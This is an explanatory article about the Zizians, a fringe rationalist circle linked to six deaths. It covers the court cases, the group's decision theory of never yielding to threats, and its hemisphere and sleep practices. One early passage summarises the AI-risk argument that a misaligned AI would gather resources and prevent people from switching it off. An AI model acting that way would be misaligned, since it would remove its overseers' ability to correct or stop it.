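# The Zizians and what the rationalist community learned about radicalization linked to AI risk

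## Who the Zizians are, the six deaths and the court cases

The Zizians are a small, loose circle of people from the fringe of the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Investigators link them to six violent deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between November 2022 and January 2025. Outsiders named the group after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose writing on ethics, the mind and artificial intelligence (AI) attracted many of them. The people it describes reject the name. Two of the six dead were associates of the circle. As of early December 2026, no court has convicted anyone of killing any of the six.

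### The community they came from

The rationalist community is a social network that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and around LessWrong, the online forum he founded. Its members try to notice their own biases, assign probabilities to their beliefs and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions sound odd. Effective altruism (EA) is an overlapping movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Many give away part of their income or choose their careers on that basis.

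Two Bay Area nonprofits come up repeatedly in the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on the danger of advanced AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning, and newcomers often entered the rationalist community through its events.

Many rationalists and effective altruists expect advanced AI to threaten human survival. They argue, roughly, that companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at almost every kind of thinking, and that nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system the goals its makers intend. A system with some other goal, and with better plans than ours, would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because those steps help with nearly any goal. People would be in its way even if it had no hatred of them, and they would not get a second attempt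 at building it safely. Effective altruists add that extinction would also take away every future generation, so even a small cut in the risk could be worth more than any other good deed. Many people in both movements doubt some step of this argument. Those who accept all of it nearly always respond with research, donations or lobbying.

### Ziz LaSota and the name

LaSota graduated in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA, and started but did not finish a master's degree in Illinois. She then moved to the Bay Area, hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She blogged as "Ziz", the name of a character in the online serial novel *Worm*. She wrote about veganism, Yudkowsky's decision theory (from which she drew a duty never to give in to wrongdoers) and the two halves of the brain, which she believed could have separate values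 and even genders. She called herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and often wore a black cape. For a time she and some friends lived on boats. They fell out with CFAR and MIRI, and in November 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest against a CFAR event in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco.

The name "Zizians" came out of that quarrel. After the protest, someone in the rationalist community anonymously published a warning that called LaSota and her friends "Zizians" and described them as a cult. They have described their outlook as "vegan anarchotranshumanist", meaning they combine veganism and anarchism with the hope that technology will free people from the limits of the human body. They say they have no clear leader and are not really a group. LaSota rejects the terms "Zizian" and "cult".

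Being labeled a Zizian can turn an acquaintance of the group into a suspect. After police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two others in 2025, a state trooper wrote that officers should question all three about crimes elsewhere with "ties with the Zizians Cult", according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. A lawyer for Daniel Blank, one of the three, answered that Blank "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested." The objection is fair, but it is hard to avoid using some name for people who lived together, disappeared together and, in the case of the Maryland three, worked on a joint defense from jail.

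Most of the people outsiders call Zizians, including LaSota, are transgender or nonbinary. Their gender identity does not explain the violence. For example, prosecutors allege that the one victim who was a witness was killed because he was about to testify.

### The deaths, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 Emma Borhanian, whom police had arrested with LaSota at the 2019 protest, reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. LaSota was alive. WHYY reported that authorities allege she faked her death to escape the charges from the protest.

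Three months later, a landlord named Curtis Lind shot and killed Borhanian, who was 31. Lind had kept a boat in the same harbor as the group's, and some of them had moved into trailers and converted box trucks on his lot in Vallejo, California. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent. Lind sued, one of them allegedly brandished a knife at him, and he started carrying a pistol. By his account, they called him in to fix a water leak on November 15, 2022, and attacked him. Lind, who was 80, described a blow to the head, about fifty stab wounds and a deep cut across the back of the neck. His attackers left a sword through his body and blinded him in one eye. When he regained consciousness, he shot two of them, killing Borhanian and wounding the other. Police contacted LaSota during the investigation but did not charge her.

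On January 2, 2023, state police in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, went to check on Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, and found both dead at home. Rita had a gunshot wound in the back of the head, and Richard had wounds in his right hand and temple. Investigators dated the deaths to December 31, 2022, partly from a neighbor's doorbell camera. The couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, had begun talking to LaSota that year, and the two had grown close over their grief for Borhanian. Later in January 2023, police searching a Philadelphia hotel room for the murder weapon found LaSota, five months after her supposed drowning. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with an investigation. A court released her on $10,000 of unsecured bail, so she paid nothing up front. She attended a hearing in August 2023 but missed the one in December.

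Lind survived the 2022 attack, but on January 17, 2025, someone stabbed him to death outside his gated property in Vallejo. He had been due to give important testimony against the people accused of the earlier attack, and prosecutors allege that his killer meant to prevent it. They charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist. From jail, Snyder dictated to reporters a long statement addressed to Yudkowsky, whom he said he no longer followed. Yudkowsky refused to read it because, he said, "audience should not be a reward for crime."

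The last two deaths came three days after Lind's, on the other side of the country. Ophelia Bauckholt, a German citizen, had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and had worked as a quantitative trader in New York. She had reportedly cut off her friends in the fall of 2023. In January 2025 she was traveling in northern Vermont with Teresa Youngblut, a 21-year-old from Seattle. A hotel employee told police that the pair wore black tactical clothing and seemed to be armed, and officers watched them intermittently for about a week. On the afternoon of January 20, David Maland, a 44-year-old Border Patrol agent and Air Force veteran, stopped their Toyota Prius on Interstate 91 in Coventry. In the gunfire that followed, Maland was shot dead, and another agent killed Bauckholt and wounded Youngblut. Investigators later found ammunition,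 a helmet, night-vision equipment, walkie-talkies and foil-wrapped phones in the car.

News coverage of the Vermont shooting led to LaSota's arrest. James Broadwater, who lived near Frostburg in western Maryland, found three strangers in black with box trucks at the end of a snow-covered dirt road. They asked to stay. He gave them until morning, then talked it over with his wife and called the state police. A dispatcher had just told trooper Brandon Jeffries about an Associated Press article on the six deaths, and Jeffries told Broadwater to search for "Zizians" online. WHYY reported that Jeffries testified that LaSota said the three were willing to leave, but none of them would give a name. He saw ammunition on their gun belts and chains on the trucks' tires. Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Blank on February 16, 2025. Authorities said LaSota had several firearms and hundreds of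 rounds of ammunition, according to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*.

### The court cases

The prosecutions are moving slowly in separate courts. Seven people were in jail awaiting trial at the start of February 2026. An eighth person's case, over the 2019 protest, has ended.

| Defendant | Charges | Plea or response | Latest position and next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, arising from the 2022 attack on Lind | Not guilty, says Dao's attorney | Repeated delays over competency; trial due January 2027 |
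| Alexander Leatham | As for Dao, plus attempted escape | Attorney has not commented | Escape charge added October 2026; trial due January 2027 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Attorney has not commented | Awaiting trial in February 2026; next date unclear |
| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: two counts of first-degree murder and other offenses. Vermont (federal): false statements when buying guns. Maryland: 17 state charges | Denied any role in her parents' deaths before the murder charges | Murder charges filed June 2026; next date unclear |
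| Teresa Youngblut | Federal: murder of Maland, assault on two other agents, firearms offenses | Not guilty (September 2025) | Prosecutors seek the death penalty; evidence hearing September 2026; trial date unclear |
| Ziz LaSota | Federal: possessing guns as a fugitive. Maryland: 12 state charges | Not guilty to the federal charge (November 2025) | Will represent herself (November 2026); trial date unclear |
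| Daniel Blank | Maryland: 15 state charges | Joint defense with LaSota and Zajko, though his lawyer has sought to distance him from them | On bail since February 2026 |
| Gwen Danielson | Misdemeanors over the 2019 protest | No contest | Sentenced April 2026 |

Nobody faces a charge over Bauckholt's death, since a federal agent shot her. Borhanian's death is legally the most unusual of the six, because prosecutors accept that Lind shot her in self-defense. They argue that Dao and Leatham are legally responsible for her death because they set off the shooting by attacking him. Briefly's *'Zizian' suspect to face charges in escape attempt from Solano County jail* places this theory under California's felony murder law. Lind will not be able to testify at the trial. Soon after Snyder's arrest, the local district attorney said the charge could carry the death penalty.

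In February 2026 the Delaware County district attorney's office said only that the deaths of Michelle Zajko's parents were still under investigation. On June 24 the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, announced that his office had charged Zajko with killing them, as Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. Before she was charged, Zajko called the couple her "adoptive guardians" in a handwritten filing in the Maryland case and suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. The wound in his temple could fit that account, but the one in his hand is harder to explain, and both sides will presumably argue about it. Jeffries wrote in a report that Blank was "under investigation" for the double killing, but prosecutors have not charged Blank with it.

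Vermont prosecutors have charged Zajko with making false statements when she bought firearms. They say officers recovered those guns from Youngblut and Bauckholt at the scene of the shootout, as Keays (2026) reported in *'Substantial concerns'*, a story that carries a correction on this point. VTDigger's *Three linked to Zizians want joint trial* (2025) instead described the charge as providing a gun for the shootout, and WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* described it similarly. Lying to a gun dealer is a crime whatever happens to the gun afterward, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the buyer knew of any plan to shoot anyone.

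Youngblut's case is the capital one. At first Youngblut faced only assault and firearms charges, which could not bring a death sentence. In August 2025 a grand jury issued a new four-count indictment that included murder, and the attorney general, Pamela Bondi, directed prosecutors to seek execution. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont* that both travelers were armed and that Youngblut got out of the car and opened fire without warning. Vermont abolished its death penalty in 1972, but federal law still applies there. The last person to receive a federal death sentence in the state, Donald Fell, had his conviction and sentence thrown out over juror misconduct and later pleaded guilty in exchange for a life sentence, WBUR reported.

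Youngblut's attorney, Steven Barth, responded in a July 2026 filing, which Keays described. Barth wrote that a federal agent had ordered Maland to make a pretextual stop, in which officers use a minor violation as an excuse because they suspect something worse. In reports written afterward, agents gave immigration as the reason for the stop, but according to Barth, officers had by then already checked Bauckholt's visa and found it valid. He added that more than thirty minutes after the stop, officers decided to force the pair out of the car on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and that the shooting came after that decision. He asked the judge to make prosecutors preserve full copies of the officers' phones, arguing that agents who had shot two people might have a personal interest in losing the evidence.

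If all of that were true, it would damage the agents' credibility and might give the defense grounds to attack the stop itself. It would also make the official account of a routine immigration check very hard to defend. It would not settle who fired first, which the murder count mostly depends on, and Barth is not reported to have named another shooter. Zajko goes much further in her own filings, claiming that the authorities framed Youngblut and arrested the Maryland three to keep them from giving evidence that would clear Youngblut. She has offered no public proof of this. The prosecutors said they would respond to Barth in court. In September 2026 the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and tried to settle the two sides' disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

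LaSota is not charged over any of the six deaths, though headlines link LaSota to all of them. The Maryland state case concerns guns, LSD, trespassing and hindering a police officer. The three defendants face possible penalties of three months to twenty years per charge, according to VTDigger. In February 2026 the court postponed the trial until June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer, and it is unclear whether it began then. Blank was released on $15,000 bail on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker, the Star Tribune reported.

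Federal prosecutors accuse LaSota of having guns while on the run from other charges, an offense that carries up to fifteen years in prison. She has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it violates her Second Amendment right to bear arms. At her first appearance, in November 2025, she refused to stand and called the case part of a "genocide" against transgender people, The Banner reported. In March 2026 her lawyer, Gary Proctor, told the court that she might be mentally incompetent to stand trial. He said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). LaSota replied that Proctor had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to defend herself. Judge James Bredar ordered a psychiatric evaluation, The Banner reported.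 It replaced a two-day hearing on whether to exclude the evidence from her arrest, according to the Associated Press.

The request for an evaluation is not a diagnosis, and it came from a lawyer LaSota was trying to dismiss. On November 12, 2026, Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota will conduct her own defense. Courts ordinarily decide whether a defendant is competent before allowing this, so the court probably found her competent, though that is an inference.

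The cases are also linked by association. Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage license, WBUR reported. The guns in the Vermont case were traced to Zajko, who was with LaSota in Maryland. These connections give detectives good reason to share information, but they do not show that anyone planned the deaths together. Prosecutors have so far charged the episodes separately.

The case that has ended, which involves no death, is that of Gwen Danielson, one of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest. In April 2026 Danielson pleaded no contest to misdemeanor charges, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Danielson told *Rolling Stone* about breaking off contact with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and no report links Danielson to any of the killings.

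## From AI risk and decision theory to never backing down

Most of the ideas behind the Zizians' outlook have thousands of peaceful adherents. LaSota took her sense of AI's importance from the rationalists, her concern for animals from veganism, and her theory of rational choice from Yudkowsky. She combined them into a much harsher view, in which nearly everyone is complicit in an atrocity and a few people are responsible for ending it. According to critics, the doctrine also holds that those few must never give in to a threat.

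### Animals, AI and heroic responsibility

LaSota set out the first part of this reasoning in *Net Negative*, a long blog post recalling a CFAR workshop on AI strategy that she attended in 2016. She was already a vegan when she learned about AI risk, and her first concern was how to make AI benefit all sentient life, not only humans. She expected AI to lead to a "singleton", a single power that controls the whole future. Whoever shaped that power's values would decide the fate of animals as well as people, perhaps permanently and on many planets.

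MIRI's researchers mostly worried about an AI that ignored human values, but LaSota also worried about one that followed them. She called meat-eaters "flesh-eating monsters" and did not trust most people's indifference to produce a universe with more good than bad. An AI that faithfully served a species that accepted factory farming might spread the practice to other star systems. She wrote that she had considered siding with those who would rather see the world destroyed than let it become a hell, but had decided to try to save it.

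She extended this concern to insects. After the 2019 protest, a critic writing as Apollo Mojave published *The Zizians*, a warning about the group. It quotes her story of killing four ants in a bathtub so that she could shower before work. She counted the ants as possibly four people, but killed them because she reasoned that turning up smelly would do more harm, given what her work might mean for the world.

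If animals are people, ordinary life involves taking part in mass killing. In a 2025 newsletter about the group, the journalist Max Read quotes a semi-sympathetic blogger's summary of LaSota's view: "carnism is a literal holocaust". The flyer for the 2019 protest applied this moral argument to AI researchers: "MIRI claims to align the seed of power. What is alignment but morality?" It also promised that good would punish anyone who built hell, which Mojave took to mean people who work toward powerful AI without being vegan.

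Many vegans think society is doing something monstrous and try to persuade people, but LaSota had little faith in persuasion. When someone at the workshop told her that another participant was considering veganism because of her, she predicted the participant would keep eating meat.

LaSota's sense of personal duty fits what rationalists call heroic responsibility, a phrase from Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Someone who takes heroic responsibility still considers the outcome theirs to secure after they have told the proper authority. The essay *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that a James Bond villain has it too, because he picks an audacious goal and pursues it with determination whatever society thinks. LaSota wrote that she had found "a wheel to partially steer the world" and would not leave it unmanned. She preferred her own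 judgment to chance, however unqualified she felt.

In 2016 she was still willing to let other people check that judgment. A more senior person at the workshop told her that her efforts would probably do more harm than good. She was afraid this was true, and offered to leave the movement permanently if two-thirds of a panel agreed. But when the same person suggested reassessing her in a year or so, she said that by then she would very likely no longer trust other people's thinking in that way.

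### Causal and timeless decision theory

The rule against yielding comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Its older rival, evidential decision theory, is the view that an agent should choose the act associated with the best outcomes, whether or not the act causes them.

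*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) uses a chewing gum example to distinguish evidential from causal decision theory. In the usual version, people who chew gum die more often of a throat disease, but only because one gene causes both the disease and the taste for gum. Chewing gum gives some protection against the disease. An evidential reasoner avoids gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. A causal reasoner chews it for the protection, and most people agree with that choice.

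Newcomb's problem supports the opposite conclusion. A very reliable predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both because the choice can't change what is already inside. Causal reasoners therefore nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1,000,000.

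Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which you chew the gum and take one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor has in effect already worked through your reasoning, so choosing one box also determines its prediction. Your choice doesn't determine whether you have the gene, so you may as well chew. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published a more general version in 2017 as *Functional Decision Theory*. The idea makes most sense for AI, because a program may meet copies of itself or rivals that have read its code.

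Their 2017 paper includes a blackmail case. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. A causal reasoner who is blackmailed pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer therefore targets causal reasoners and never contacts agents who would refuse to pay.

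The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point decades earlier. The LessWrong digest *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces a passage in which he noted that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a rational agent should nearly always do at least as well as a rock. He argued that the agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats."

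An example with invented numbers shows when never backing down works. Suppose that a person loses 10 by yielding to a threat and 100 by fighting it. Extortionists always threaten people known to yield, and have probability *q* of threatening people known to fight.

- Expected cost of a policy of yielding: 1 × 10 = 10
- Expected cost of a policy of resisting: *q* × 100 = 100*q*

Resisting has the lower expected loss only if 100*q* is less than 10, or *q* is below 0.1. If extortionists threaten resisters 2% of the time, a resister expects to lose 2, while a yielder loses 10. If they threaten resisters half the time, a resister expects to lose 50.

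In general, refusing to yield becomes the worse policy when the share of refusers targeted by mistake exceeds the loss from yielding divided by the loss from fighting. If Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer were fallible, their figures would put that threshold at one in a thousand. If fighting means death or life in prison, and yielding means moving a trailer, deterrence has to be almost perfect for fighting to be the better policy.

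Philosophers and rationalists also disagree about what to do once the letter has arrived. In a critique of the 2017 paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the standard view in his field, which is that in some situations, such as blackmail, it would be better to be irrational. On that view, a disposition to refuse is worth having, but refusing is still a mistake once you have received the letter. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions, and that the rationalists' subject should be called "commitment theory". Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that a commitment you would drop on receiving the letter never protected you. But even a firm commitment helps only if the blackmailer can tell what you are committed to before choosing a victim.

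In an early post quoted in *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives*, LaSota described a file of commitments to herself and said that if she failed to carry one out, she would lose the file's power forever. Anyone who thinks a reputation for never backing down is equally fragile will see even a trivial concession as ruinous.

### Landlords and police officers

Mojave bluntly summarizes the group's conclusion: "Zizians do not think it is ever valid to surrender." The reasoning is that giving in means choosing a strategy that invites coercion, while fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) similarly describes the rule as a duty always to escalate when threatened. Both are outsiders' accounts. LaSota wrote that in 2016 she "didn't really believe in applications of timeless decision theory between humans", though even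 then she wondered whether it placed her under an obligation.

Mojave objects that the group ignored differences in power, and that someone too weak to deter the other side will end up in jail or dead. That is true, but the rule of never backing down would fail against a landlord or a police officer even if the two sides were evenly matched, because neither chooses whom to confront by predicting who will resist.

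A landlord asks everyone on the lot for rent, so in the illustration *q* is 1, and a tenant loses 10 by paying or 100 by fighting. A police officer who pulls over a car usually knows nothing about the driver's views on surrender, and an officer who knew would probably call for backup. Looking ready for a fight can even raise *q*. Tactical clothing and an apparent weapon first drew officers' attention to Youngblut and Bauckholt.

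Institutions can also commit themselves not to back down. Schelling observed that a firm that hands its unpaid debts to a collection agency is no longer available to hear the debtors' pleas or threats. Eviction through the courts works similarly. A tenant who frightens the landlord still has to deal with the sheriff's deputies, and if the state gave way to everyone who fought hard enough, many more people would soon fight it. By the group's own logic, then, the state, which is far stronger than the group, should never surrender either.

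In any case, a lawful claim for rent is not blackmail. In this branch of decision theory, a threat is roughly a plan to do something you would not otherwise want to do, only to change someone else's behavior. *A Dissent on Honesty* gives the example of bandits who demand a traveler's gold and will kill him for it if he refuses. This is not a "decision-theoretic threat", because they value the gold more than they mind the murder, so a policy of refusing would not deter them.

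Eviction resembles the bandits' demand in that the landlord wants the land back whether or not the warning produces any rent. But the two are very different morally, because the tenant has used the land and owes an agreed price for it, so the arrangement belongs with Yudkowsky's offers of trade. If anyone on Lind's lot made a threat in the theory's sense, it was the tenant who allegedly brandished a knife.

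So the original theory supports much less than the group's rule. An agent who follows it refuses to pay a blackmailer when a policy of refusing would have prevented the blackmail. The agent still steps out of the way of a falling boulder, pays the rent and pulls over for the police, because a policy of refusing would not prevent any of those situations. Refusing also does not involve attacking anyone. The victim in the 2017 paper keeps the $1,000 and does not go after the blackmailer.

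The theory can still do some harm. If refusal deters well enough, it can be the right policy even when the occasional failure is fatal. People also have to estimate *q*, and someone who believes they are fighting for all sentient life may easily guess too low.

### Did belief cause the violence?

Brennan, a rationalist, writes that the stabbing and the shootout happened "really actually because they believed an obscure version of decision theory". Isolation and experiments with sleep probably made the theory more persuasive and clear thinking harder. But members of the circle had argued for it seriously and coherently for years before there were any weapons. Brennan's best example is Snyder, who apparently had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If that is right, LaSota could hardly have been controlling him.

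Brennan contrasts this with the view of many academics who study abusive groups, which is that threats, sleep deprivation, isolation and a manipulative leader drive members' behavior, and the beliefs are rationalizations. The academics' view better explains why almost none of the many people who have read Yudkowsky's decision theory have become violent. Belief in the theory cannot be enough to make someone violent, even if belief in the group's much more extreme version comes closer.

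Snyder's case is also weaker evidence than it first appears. He applied for a marriage license with Youngblut, which suggests he was close to at least one other person connected to the group. The evidence doesn't fully support Brennan's claim that nobody had an opportunity to exercise coercive control. Brennan also concedes that anything they say about the group's inner workings is speculative, since its members cut off their former friends.

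Some of the violence may also have had ordinary motives that don't depend on decision theory. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to silence him as a witness. The 2022 attack on him came a few days before officers were due to carry out the eviction, according to Read, so it may have grown out of a dispute over housing and money.

Gwen Danielson, who had lived with LaSota before breaking with the circle, argues in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character* (2026) that LaSota's beliefs, as Danielson understood them, contradict the killings. They say her harshest positions concerned a rare kind of person who openly wants to destroy the world, and they suspect that others applied her ideas badly. One reader replied with a line attributed to LaSota: "Don't trust anyone over 30 with a kill count of 0".

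Danielson knew LaSota far better than LaSota's critics did. But Danielson admits to speculating about everything after the break, and was asking for a way back into the community when writing the account. The account also bears more on LaSota's responsibility than on whether belief mattered, since a person who misunderstands a doctrine can still act on the misunderstanding.

The belief and the ordinary motives probably explain different things. The eviction explains why the quarrel was with Lind, but not why people living in trailers and converted trucks would, as prosecutors allege, try to kill him when they could have driven away. A rule against ever surrendering helps explain that. It explains less about the killing of Lind in 2025, for which prosecutors allege a practical motive, and it is hard to see how it helps explain the deaths of the Zajkos. How much it explains about the Vermont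 shooting depends largely on who fired first and why, and no jury has heard that evidence.

### How much fear of AI explains

None of the victims had a role in AI. LaSota and her friends had a quarrel with AI researchers, but they pursued it through blog posts, masks and a flyer. If fear of AI had been the main driver, at least some of the violence would probably have been against people who build it or who the group thought were mishandling the danger.

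Danielson attributes the hardening of LaSota's views to other causes: her disillusionment with the rationalist community, the hostility that followed the 2019 protest, death threats, what they describe as torture by the police, and the strain of living among people who accept factory farming. They write that LaSota came to find it hard to imagine trusting anyone but a subset of vegans. Danielson worked on AI safety and still thinks it urgent, so they had no obvious reason to overlook AI if it had been the main cause. But they have sued the police, which gave them a reason to dwell on police conduct.

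Still, AI matters to the story because it drew LaSota to the Bay Area, and the boats where she and Danielson lived began as cheap housing for people who wanted to work on AI safety. It also raised the stakes of everything else. An interviewee familiar with the group told Brennan that its worldview offered "a story in which they matter". He said such a story can make small things seem enormous and enormous things seem small, so that a gunfight with the police feels no more exceptional than an argument about the dishes.

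Most people who worry about AI are afraid that it will kill everyone. LaSota wanted to prevent that too, but she was also afraid of what humans would do to other creatures if they kept control. Even without AI, the group would have been angry about the treatment of animals and had grievances against the police and its landlord. Its beliefs about animals gave it much of its reason to see ordinary people as accomplices in mass murder.

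Commenters on Danielson's post compared the group with people accused of more recent attacks on AI companies. One argued that the best-known suspects put humans first and opposed transhumanism, which is nearly the opposite of LaSota's outlook. Another replied that one of those suspects had acknowledged the influence of LessWrong writers on AI safety. The alleged targets in those cases had a connection to AI, unlike the Zizians' alleged targets.

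## Psychological techniques, recruitment and isolation

LaSota and her friends also had a theory of the mind that gave them reasons to dismiss almost anyone who told them they were wrong. By the 2022 attack on Lind, they seem to have had few people left in their lives who would tell them so.

### Two people in one head

The theory grew out of fairly ordinary self-help. Danielson, who met LaSota at LessWrong meetups in 2016, writes that LaSota's early posts on self-trust partly continued CFAR's ideals. LaSota was also responding to rationalists who forced themselves to work by setting penalties for slacking. She thought that real altruism comes from the heart, and that social pressure and self-restraint do not strengthen it. What is in a person's heart matters a great deal on that view, and she came to believe that she could find out what it was.

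As Mojave explains LaSota's terms, a person's "structure" is their identity, their skills and everything else that follows from the strategy they have chosen in life. Their "core" is the part that chooses the strategy and that counts morally. LaSota held that everyone has two cores, one in each hemisphere of the brain, and that each is a full person who can have their own gender. Someone with one male and one female hemisphere would therefore be bigender. Danielson, who has a separate name for each of their hemispheres, claims the hemisphere theory as their own unpublished work and says the versions online distort it.

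LaSota also classified hemispheres morally. According to a summary by the blogger Slimepriestess, which Read quotes, one person in 20 has a single good hemisphere and therefore sees every creature roughly as most people see a child. One in 400 has two good hemispheres. Everyone else is "nongood", meaning neutral or evil, and serves as a puppet of an evil system.

These figures look calculated rather than observed. One in 400 is one in 20 multiplied by itself, as if each hemisphere had an independent one-in-20 chance of being good. But then about one person in ten would have exactly one good hemisphere, so the figures are inconsistent. A commenter on Danielson's post who had taken notes on LaSota's blog reported that LaSota called goodness a "permanent attribute". Her evidence was experiments on herself and "examining a few other people".

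Neuroscience offers the theory little support. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres to control epilepsy. They found that each hemisphere could respond to things the other had not seen, and philosophers still argue about whether such a patient has one mind or two. In nearly everyone else the bundle is intact and the hemispheres constantly share information. Nothing in that research suggests that one hemisphere can be good and the other evil, or that each has its own gender. People's accounts of being transgender or nonbinary don't depend on the hemisphere theory, so its weakness is no reason to doubt them.

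The sorting damaged judgment mainly by giving a reason to dismiss criticism before considering it. If about nineteen people in twenty are nongood, nearly all criticism comes from someone with suspect motives, and because the attribute is permanent, those critics can never earn a hearing. Danielson says that after the 2019 protest LaSota mostly accepted a still harsher idea, that any moral flaw signals eventual total corruption. Danielson attributes this idea to Borhanian, who is dead and cannot respond.

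### Debucketing and sleep

Debucketing was the group's term for separating ideas that a person has fused, such as "my family would be ashamed of this" and "this is wrong". This can be healthy, and therapists do something similar. The group wanted to free people from social constraints so that they could pursue their moral ideals. They also used the word for separating the brain's hemispheres and giving each its own awareness. Read compares this state to dissociative identity disorder, a disputed diagnosis in which one person seems to have several identities.

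Some social constraints are worth keeping. A feeling that a plan would horrify your friends is often a sound warning, even if you can't defend it in an argument. People who learn to treat that feeling as mere conditioning lose the warning, and the Zizians were losing it while they adopted some very unusual theories.

Unihemispheric sleep supposedly let one half of the brain sleep while the other stayed awake. The group hoped it would help separate the hemispheres, "jailbreak" the mind and strengthen commitment to the cause. Dolphins and some seals and birds sleep this way, but people do not. Researchers at Brown University reported in 2016 that on a person's first night in an unfamiliar place, part of the left hemisphere sleeps more lightly than the right and reacts more to odd sounds. This is the nearest human equivalent, but it is much weaker. Both halves are still asleep, and no one has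 shown that a person can learn to keep one awake.

In practice, anyone who attempts this loses sleep. Sleep loss dulls attention and memory, makes emotions harder to control and can eventually cause hallucinations and delusions. People also tend to underestimate how impaired they are. An exhausted person drifting in and out of sleep may hear voices or sense a presence, and someone who expects to meet a second person in their own head could easily take that for success. It is unclear how much sleep, if any, the people later accused of violence lost.

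In 2018 Maia Pasek, a friend of LaSota's, died by suicide, allegedly while the group was experimenting with sleep. An anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota wrote that Pasek had not done it correctly, and reportedly also cited the death to Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, as proof that the technique was effective. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and these accounts cannot establish one. LaSota's responses are worrying in any case, because someone who attributes bad results to incorrect practice and treats a death as proof of effectiveness would not accept any outcome as evidence against the technique.

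### From the boats to the 2019 protest

The group's isolation began with a housing plan. Danielson had bought a sailboat to live on cheaply, and in January 2017 LaSota offered to pay the docking fees if she could move aboard. A couple of months later the two came up with the Rationalist Fleet, a small set of boats where people working on AI safety and effective altruism could live cheaply without needing corporate jobs. The group bought a Second World War-era tugboat, renamed it the *Caleb* and sailed it from Alaska to California.

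The boats were a poor place to think about AI. The Nation (2025) described dismal conditions and cramped sleeping quarters, and the group struggled to maintain the tugboat and eventually abandoned it. People on board also could not easily walk away from a quarrel. A commenter on Danielson's post said that a blog entry by LaSota described her threatening to kill Danielson during an argument about money while the two were alone on the water, though the commenter added that LaSota might not call it a threat. The commenter also said that, in the discussion below the entry, LaSota wrote of killing any "single good" friend or follower who stepped out of line.

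Meanwhile, LaSota's theories about hemispheres and her behavior at earlier events worried Salamon, who tried to keep her out of a fellowship program. A committee overruled Salamon, but after more of CFAR's staff raised concerns, the organization stopped inviting LaSota to its events.

LaSota and her friends alleged that CFAR and MIRI discriminated against trans women and ignored animals in their plans for AI. They also alleged that MIRI's leaders had used donors' money to pay off a former staff member who had accused them of statutory rape and a cover-up. According to a commenter on Danielson's post, the sexual accusation was false, and MIRI had paid a fairly small sum to someone who had harassed its staff for at least six months, impersonated them and sent police to their homes. The commenter estimated the sum at between $20,000 and $60,000 from memories of MIRI's tax filings, so this was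 not an official reply.

As another commenter pointed out, even a small payment was awkward for an organization whose researchers had developed a theory of why one shouldn't pay blackmailers. The first commenter replied that the harasser could have earned far more in an ordinary technology job, so the payment would not tempt anyone to copy him. That is reasonable if the aim is to make extortion unprofitable, but it would not satisfy people who believed that any concession was a surrender. Danielson now disagrees with some of what they once wrote about MIRI, but largely stands by their criticism of CFAR.

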